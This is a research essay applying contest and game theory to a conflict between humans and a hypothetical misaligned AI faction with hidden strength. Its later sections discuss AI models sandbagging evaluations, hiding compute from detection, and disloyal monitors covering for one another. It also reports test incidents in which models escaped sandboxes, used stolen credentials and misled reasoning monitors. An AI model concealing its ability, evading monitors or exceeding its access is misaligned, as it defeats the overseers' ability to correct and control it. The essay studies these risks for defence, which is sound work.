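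Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, studied private values with 176 students at the University of South Carolina. One player chose an effort, and the other saw it before choosing their own. In two of the three versions, a computer drew each player's value for the prize from between 100 and 900 points. Both players saw both values in one of these versions, and each saw only their own in the other. Everyone played 30 rounds, three of which counted towards their pay, and earned $20.83 on average.

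The table shows averages for the last 15 rounds. Profit excludes the 1,000 points each player received at the start of a round.

| | Values public, predicted → actual | Values private, predicted → actual |
|---|---|---|
| First mover's effort | 138 → 243 | 128 → 240 |
| Second mover's effort | 89 → 208 | 104 → 198 |
| First mover's profit | 183 → 38 | 174 → 57 |
| Second mover's profit | 183 → 82 | 167 → 54 |

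Players spent roughly twice what they should have, whether values were public or private. Second movers overspent too, even though their best reply depended only on their own value and the effort they had just seen, so uncertainty about the rival can't be the whole explanation.

Simple rules of thumb fit the data better. First movers spent about half their own value on average. Second movers often matched or slightly exceeded the first mover's effort, or spent so little that their chance of winning was below 10%. A first mover who always spends half its own value doesn't react to what it knows about its rival, which may be why hiding values changed so little. When second movers could see the first mover's value, they correctly ignored it.

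### When only one side knows what the prize is worth

Rentschler (2010), in *Asymmetric Information in Common-Value Auctions and Contests*, tested contests for a prize worth the same to both players. The 200 students, all at Texas A&M University, played either lottery contests or all-pay auctions for prizes worth between 25 and 225 experimental dollars, at 160 to the real dollar. In half of the groups, one player in each pair saw an estimate of the prize's value that was accurate to within 8 experimental dollars, while in the other half neither player did. Each student played up to 30 rounds against changing opponents and earned $25.57 on average.

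| | Average effort, predicted → actual | Average payoff, predicted → actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, neither informed | 31.3 → 48.4 | 31.3 → 9.4 |
| Lottery contest, informed player | 26.5 → 61.0 | 31.2 → 22.7 |
| Lottery contest, uninformed player | 29.4 → 35.0 | 29.7 → −3.2 |
| All-pay auction, neither informed | 62.5 → 59.5 | 0 → −1.7 |
| All-pay auction, informed player | 38.5 → 61.1 | 27.3 → 26.4 |
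| All-pay auction, uninformed player | 45.9 → 34.1 | 0 → −6.1 |

Informed players gained from their information. In the lottery contest, they earned 13.3 more than the baseline, which is what players earned in contests where neither side was informed. The predicted advantage, before any prizes were drawn, was 5.7. Uninformed players earned 12.5 less than that baseline, against a predicted loss of 1.5. In the all-pay auction, informed players gained 28.1, less than the 33.2 predicted, and the uninformed players' loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

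The experiment also contradicts Wärneryd's result that the uninformed side wins a lottery contest more often. In equilibrium, the uninformed side would have won about 54% of the contests with these prizes, but informed players won more than half. Rentschler's figures for the informed players' share of wins are inconsistent, with one giving 51% and another implying 68%. The average payoffs and efforts imply that informed players collected about 72% of the total value of the prizes, compared with 53% in equilibrium.

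The prediction failed because the two sides made different mistakes. Uninformed players in the lottery contest spent close to the equilibrium amount, while informed players spent more than twice as much as they should have. About a third of informed players' efforts were high enough to lose money on average against a rival playing the equilibrium. Only 8% of uninformed players' efforts in the lottery contest and 4% in the all-pay auction were that high. With practice, uninformed players almost stopped making this mistake, but many informed players kept making it.

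Rentschler attributes this to overconfidence in the value of private information. The same problem appeared in extra all-pay auctions where both players received their own estimates, so it doesn't depend on an uninformed rival. Some players spent their full estimate, which guarantees a loss or almost no profit.

One-sided information reduced total effort in the all-pay auction from 119 to 95, roughly as predicted. In the lottery contest, it left total effort almost unchanged at about 96, far above the predicted 59.

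### Do weak players give up?

In an all-pay auction with private values, even weak players should usually make a small effort. Aycinena, Baltaduonis and Rentschler (2019), in *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, compared auctions in which the prize had a private value, a common value or a mixture of the two. Average effort was above the equilibrium level in all three, and players often chose very low or very high efforts. When part of the value was common, they often spent so much that they could expect to lose money even if they won.

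*Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) reports experiments in which average behaviour was consistent with theory, which predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. But the average hid a split between low-ability players, many of whom made little or no effort, and high-ability players, who tried too hard. The number of rivals may also matter. *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2014) found that low-skilled students made less effort when 20 players competed for ten prizes than when two competed for one.

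Dropping out is sometimes only a small mistake. In the earlier all-pay example, with private values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a player who values the prize at 0.3 should spend 0.045 and can expect to earn only 0.045. That player therefore loses very little by giving up, but the decision can matter a lot to a rival who would otherwise have had to keep competing.

The uninformed players in Rentschler's all-pay auctions made no effort about a quarter of the time. That was reasonable, since any effort they might choose in equilibrium had an expected payoff of zero. But they didn't randomise as theory requires. On average, each player chose their most frequent effort 44% of the time, and 62% of efforts were multiples of five. A rival who noticed these habits could exploit them by choosing a slightly higher effort.

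### Telling players how many rivals they have

Hiding the number of rivals can reduce overspending. In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), players could either take a fixed payment or enter a lottery contest. In some versions, entrants learned how many others had entered and then chose their efforts.

In theory, telling entrants how many rivals they face shouldn't change average total effort, because entrants who don't know the number should already allow for each possibility. When the fixed payment was low and entry was common, disclosing the number of entrants had no effect on total effort, as predicted. When the payment was high and entry was rare, disclosure raised total effort sharply, even though a player who knows they are the only entrant can win without spending anything. Players who knew they had just one or two rivals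 overspent by more than enough to offset those cases.

Boosey and colleagues attribute this to both the joy of winning and regret about entering. Someone who gives up a large payment in order to enter a contest has more to regret if they lose. Players who didn't know the number of entrants seem to have held back because they might have been alone. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, players also overspent much less when they had a real chance of being alone.

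This depends on the possibility that there is no rival, so it differs from hiding a known rival's strength. But it suggests that telling people they have few competitors can make them fight harder than the models predict.

### Hiding strength on purpose

Some evidence suggests that people conceal their strength when they expect a rival to learn from their behaviour. In a series of laboratory procurement auctions, bidders disguised their costs more often when the buyer published every bid than when it published only the winning one. This supports the idea that a strong player may hold back in an early contest. In another experiment, players in a contest partly decided by luck could spend publicly or privately, and they did the vast majority of their spending privately.

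These experiments concern bids and spending, so they don't show how well people can feign weakness once their rival suspects them. They also don't test whether proof of strength would lead two sides to settle.

### Do stronger types really exert more effort?

An experimenter in a laboratory knows each player's strength, but researchers studying contests elsewhere usually see only what the players do. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test, without observing strength, whether stronger players act more aggressively.

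Suppose a player chooses an effort b, which gives it a probability P(b) of winning and costs it T(b) on average. If the player values the prize at v and has chosen its best effort, a little more effort should add as much to its expected winnings as to its costs:

v · P′(b) = T′(b), so v = T′(b) / P′(b)

Data on everyone's efforts are enough to estimate the right-hand side. If the equilibrium model is correct, the value this formula implies should rise with effort. The test checks whether it does, assuming that the players' strengths are independent draws from the same distribution.

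Hsu and colleagues' method covers contests, but it can't reveal much about the simplest lottery contest. T′(b) is 1 in that contest and extra effort always has diminishing returns, so the implied value rises with effort whatever the players do, and even students following a bad rule of thumb would pass the test. In a two-player all-pay auction, the implied value is 1/g(b), where g(b) measures how common an effort of b is. Players therefore pass only if higher efforts are less common, so a large cluster of very high efforts would make them fail.

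Hsu and colleagues applied the test to auctions for asphalt paving contracts. They found evidence against the model in data where an earlier study had detected collusion, but not in data where that study had found no collusion. This gives some support to the idea that competitors who don't collude bid more aggressively when their costs are lower. However, losing firms don't pay their bids in these auctions, so the result is only indirect evidence about contests.

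### From students to AI systems

The small stakes may explain much of the overspending. In Rentschler's experiment, the average prize was worth about 78 cents. If winning gave players extra pleasure worth about 43 cents, their effort in lottery contests where neither side was informed would exactly match the equilibrium. That pleasure would hardly matter in a conflict over something enormously valuable, unless it grew with the prize, which national pride or a leader's reputation might cause.

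People also come closer to the predicted effort with practice. In Brookins and colleagues' private-value contests, total effort was 2.6 times the predicted amount in the first 15 rounds and 1.9 times in the last 15. A decisive conflict may happen only once, so the early rounds could be the better guide to it.

The players in these experiments also knew the possible values and how likely each one was. The contest experiments with private values or information about the prize don't test what happens when a side never considered its opponent's actual type. Practice with an announced distribution doesn't prepare a side for that mistake, which could be the most dangerous one when facing an AI system of unknown ability.

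These experiments are also limited because their players were human. In Rentschler's lottery contests with one informed player, the informed side did most of the overspending. An AI system hiding its strength from humans would be on the informed side, where experiments with students are least likely to be a good guide. The joy of winning and regret about entering are explanations of human behaviour, and an AI system might have no equivalent of either, or might have learned to imitate both.

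Results about the human side seem more likely to carry over, and overspending by that side might not be bad. In the earlier example, where the hidden underdog has a unit cost of 2 or 8, suppose the visible side spends 55% more than the equilibrium amount, as students did when neither player was informed. If the hidden side expects this and responds optimally, the visible side's chance of losing falls from 25% to 19%, while its average payoff falls only from 0.625 to 0.618.

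## A misaligned AI faction with hidden strength against a visible aligned side

Models in which one side's strength is visible and the other's is hidden fit a conflict between people and a misaligned AI faction only if people's strength is visible and the faction can hide its own. Nobody has found such a faction, but researchers can still measure how much the aligned side reveals and how much a faction could conceal.

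The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

### How visible the aligned side is

The aligned side's hardware is fairly easy to count, because companies sell AI chips openly and report the revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate the world's stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal to one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

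Most chips also have a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. It is harder to tell who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's use by converting the electrical capacity the company added each year into chips, based on Nvidia's overall sales mix.

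Ability is much less public. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how well the company's models compress text before the later stages of training, and noted that labs rarely share such figures (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported that the charts include three unreleased models, the newest of which is well ahead of Anthropic's best public one (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

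Outsiders also generally overestimated how much computing these models took to train, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, cited in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art. In contest terms, outsiders overestimated the company's effort and underestimated its ability.

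Even evaluators with inside access can't pass on everything they learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

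So outsiders can see most of the aligned side's budget but little of its ability. But the secrecy that protects companies from each other may not protect them from a faction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help build their successors. A system doing that work could see things the public can't. If a faction had members inside several labs, it might know more about the aligned side than the labs know about one another.

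### Could a faction hide its own computers?

A faction that wanted its own hardware would need a place to house it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features.

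The table shows how long it would take to train a model at each of these sizes. It assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training. The lower figure, 10²⁵ operations, is the level at which Anthropic now recommends that regulation start.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Visible from space if nobody hides it? | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
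|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell apart | 8 years | 10 months |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 8 years |

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They also warn that their detection limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

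A cluster that inspectors might miss could therefore, in under a year, train a model using as much compute as went into most 2026 Claude releases. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. The times in the table also leave out the experiments needed to find a good training method. But a faction that had stolen a finished model wouldn't have to train one.

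The total amount of hidden hardware is easier to bound than the size of any one site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total, and a faction is unlikely to own more than a fraction of those. In the General Lotto game, a secret budget matters only if it might exceed the visible one. Even if the faction owned all million chips, its budget would not exceed the aligned side's as long as the aligned side could use just over 5% of the known chips for its defence.

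Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because they doubt that anyone can detect secret data centres reliably. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using suppliers' records and checking building designs for hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose interviewing researchers and cooling technicians, and having undercover officers pose as chip dealers.

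These methods could expose a faction that needed human help to build a data centre, but not one that ran on declared chips in a declared building, because its hardware would look normal. Inspectors can check what declared chips are running and cut the power in an emergency. That may stop a forbidden training run, but inspectors couldn't tell a permitted system with the wrong loyalties from any other permitted system.

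### Reaching other people's computers

A faction could also break into other people's computers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

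In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the same model also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

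These incidents are evidence that AI systems can reach external computers, but not that any system has secret holdings. In a later assessment that added a fourth incident, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what had happened.

How long the incidents went unnoticed is more relevant to hidden strength. Neither of the first two companies that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

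Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that everything was happening in a simulation. A faction trying to mislead a monitor might succeed more easily than a model that wasn't trying to.

Motives were harder to establish than actions. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. If a developer with complete records can change its mind about one model doing one task, outsiders will struggle to judge how much a hidden faction values winning.

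### Why a well-meaning AI might hide its ability

Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of their ability. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that it could be a mistake to treat an AI that does this as hostile.

In Mohseni's model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned. A capable AI can show its ability or hide it. Hiding slightly reduces its payoff, and an evaluation sometimes detects it. Humans then decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue, and every type of AI prefers to continue.

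Suppose humans get a payoff of 1 from continuing with a weak AI, 4 with a capable aligned one and −16 with a capable misaligned one, and 0 from halting. If capable AIs are equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, continuing with one has an average payoff of −6, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be capable.

If humans let only weak-looking AIs continue, every capable AI has a reason to look weak. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 to the AI, hiding its strength reduces its payoff by 0.1, and the evaluation detects 30% of the AIs that hide. A capable AI then gets 0 by being honest and an average of 0.6 by hiding. Aligned and misaligned AIs both hide, so humans can't tell from hiding whether an AI is misaligned.

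If 10% of AIs are capable, this lowers the humans' average payoff from 0.90 to 0.48. The result depends on several conditions:

- Capability and alignment are independent.
- Humans would rather halt an AI they know to be capable, on average.
- The cost of hiding is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.
- Capable AIs are rare enough that humans still trust AIs that look weak. In this example, no more than about 19% of AIs can be capable.

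Better detection reduces the damage long before it stops the hiding. If the evaluation catches 80% of hidden ability instead of 30%, the humans' average payoff recovers to 0.78, but hiding is still worthwhile. Misaligned AIs become honest only when the detection rate passes 90%. An aligned AI has even more reason to hide, because it also values the good it would do by continuing. If it weights the humans' payoff at 0.25, it keeps hiding until the rate reaches 95%, so only aligned AIs hide when the rate is between 90% and 95%.

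The model's weak point is that it defines "aligned" as valuing human welfare, which an AI can do while deceiving the people it wants to help. If developers could train aligned AIs to be honest even when honesty would get them halted, only misaligned AIs would hide, and hiding would again be a warning sign.

Mohseni concludes that humans shouldn't decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone. Suppose they instead let an openly capable AI continue if it passes an alignment check, which every aligned AI passes and three quarters of misaligned ones fail. They still halt any AI they catch hiding its ability. With the original detection rate of 30%, aligned AIs now do best to be open about their ability, while misaligned ones still prefer to hide it. The humans' average payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.54, and hiding becomes evidence of misalignment. But nobody yet has an alignment check this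 reliable for very capable AIs.

### When a faction would rather be seen

The AIs in Mohseni's model can't resist being halted, but a faction that could fight back might sometimes prefer people to know how strong it was.

In a lottery contest, as before, a weak faction gains by seeming even weaker, and a dominant faction gains by revealing its strength. A growing faction may gain by staying hidden until very late. Suppose the aligned side assumes that a quiet faction is a tenth as able as itself. It then exerts 0.083 units of effort, the same as it would exert against a faction it knew to be ten times as able as itself. The faction therefore gains by revealing its strength only when it is more than ten times as able as the aligned side.

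If the aligned side also values winning ten times as much as the faction does, it is harder to discourage, and that threshold rises from 10 to 1,000. A growing faction has reason to stay quiet for longer when people expect less of a quiet rival and when they have more to lose.

In a fixed-budget contest, a faction never gains by being seen.

### When some of the aligned side is disloyal

The aligned side may also be wrong about its own strength. Suppose official figures give it 95% of resources and the faction 5%, but AI systems that secretly favour the faction control 20 of those 95 points. The true split is then 75 to 25.

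The table shows how this changes the faction's prospects if both sides use everything they have. It also shows two other ways the official figures could be wrong by 20 points.

| What is really true | Aligned side | Faction | Faction's chance in a lottery contest | Faction's share in a General Lotto game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official figures are right | 95 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 20 points of the aligned side's resources don't work | 75 | 5 | 6.3% | 3.3% |
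| The faction has 20 more points hidden elsewhere | 95 | 25 | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 points are disloyal | 75 | 25 | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Hidden disloyalty is worse for the aligned side than an equally large hidden reserve, because it weakens the aligned side as well as strengthening the faction. The faction's chance of winning the lottery contest rises fivefold, and its share in the General Lotto game rises more than sixfold.

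The General Lotto figure assumes that the disloyal systems are spread evenly over all fronts. If they instead alone control some fronts, and the faction knows which, it can take those fronts, 21% of the total, without a fight. The faction's share would then be 24% if those systems stayed where they were, or 34% if they could also be used elsewhere.

Buying more of the same resources doesn't solve this problem. If 20 of every 95 units the aligned side buys are disloyal, the faction's chance of winning the lottery contest never falls below 21%, however many units the aligned side buys. Finding and replacing half of the original disloyal systems would reduce that chance from 25% to 15%.

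Copies of one model probably share its loyalties, so they may all be disloyal together. Suppose all 20 points run on copies of a model that has a 5% chance of being disloyal. The faction's chance of winning is 5% if the model is loyal and 25% if it is disloyal, which averages to 6%. Using several unrelated models would leave the average unchanged but make a sudden loss of all 20 points much less likely.

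Disloyal systems could also protect each other. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything unless a monitor catches them. If the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as those variants spread.

For example, suppose aligned variants leave 40% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones would lose an average of 50% if every monitor were loyal. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of 20%. Misaligned variants die out if they make up 5% of the population but take over if they make up 25%, so the outcome could depend on how far the official figures are from the truth. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

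### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

Most of the earlier results hold only if both sides share a prior belief about the faction's strength, which seems unlikely here. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They are writing about rival states, but Goldstein makes a similar point about humans and AI systems.

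Even experts with access to the same material can disagree. METR worked from a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

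Such disagreements can greatly affect plans. Suppose a faction is either as able as the aligned side or a hundredth as able, and the two sides fight a lottery contest.

| Assumed chance that the faction is an equal | Aligned side's effort | Its chance of beating an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.010 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.053 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.111 | 33% |

An adviser who thinks an equal rival is 50% likely would recommend about eleven times as much effort as one who thinks it is 1% likely.

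A side can plan without probabilities by minimising regret, the gap between what it gets and what it could have got if it had known its rival's type. Suppose the faction sees the aligned side's effort before choosing its own, which is plausible if the aligned side is visible. The aligned side will regret making too little effort if the faction is equally strong, and too much if the faction is weak. An effort of 0.068 makes the two regrets equal, at about 0.058 each. The aligned side then always beats a weak faction and beats an equally strong one 26% of the time.

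The recommended effort depends heavily on the stakes. If winning becomes ten times as valuable to the aligned side but no more valuable to the faction, the same rule gives an effort of 0.81, which beats an equal faction 90% of the time.

With this rule, people don't have to agree on how likely each type is, but they still have to agree on which types to consider. Adding a faction twice as able as the aligned side raises the recommended effort from 0.81 to 1.28, however unlikely people think such a faction is. A count of hidden chips can put an upper limit on a faction's budget, but nothing comparable exists for hidden ability or disloyalty.

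### Stakes and growth

In the lottery models, saved effort counts as a gain even if defeat would make it worthless. The fixed-budget models have the opposite flaw of giving unused resources no value. Chips held back from defence have other uses, which are valuable if no misaligned faction exists.

A rough calculation combines the two. Suppose a faction controls the million unaccounted-for chips. In the General Lotto game, it would win 25% of the value at stake if the aligned side devoted 2 million chips to defence, 10% against 5 million and 5% against 10 million. Using all 19.2 million known chips would reduce the faction's share only to 2.6%. The first few million chips provide most of the protection, so the aligned side could leave the rest for other work. This assumes that the two sides' chips are equally effective and that the faction controls none of the aligned side's chips.

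The models also treat hidden strength as fixed, while a real faction could grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The aligned side benefits from this growth too, so a faction gains relative strength only if it grows faster. Better training methods could also make a hidden cluster more capable without adding chips. In the earlier table, cutting the number of operations needed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ reduces the training time on 10,000 chips from ten months to one.

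Any proven limit on a faction's strength goes out of date as the faction grows. Suppose inspectors prove that a faction has at most a tenth of the aligned side's compute. If the faction's compute could double every year relative to the aligned side's, the aligned side would be guaranteed more compute for only about 3.3 years. If the faction could also double what it got from each chip every year, again relative to the aligned side, the aligned side would be guaranteed more effective compute for only about 1.7 years.

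Growth also makes it harder for humans to decide when to act. Mohseni applies the commitment problem to an AI that will need humans less as it becomes more capable. Humans should halt its development if they expect a later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now. Mohseni recommends building the means for the AI to make binding promises while humans can still halt it. If the AI's strength is hidden, humans may not know how much time they have. Setting a date for that work would therefore be safer than waiting for signs of strength, which a growing faction would have strong reason to hide.
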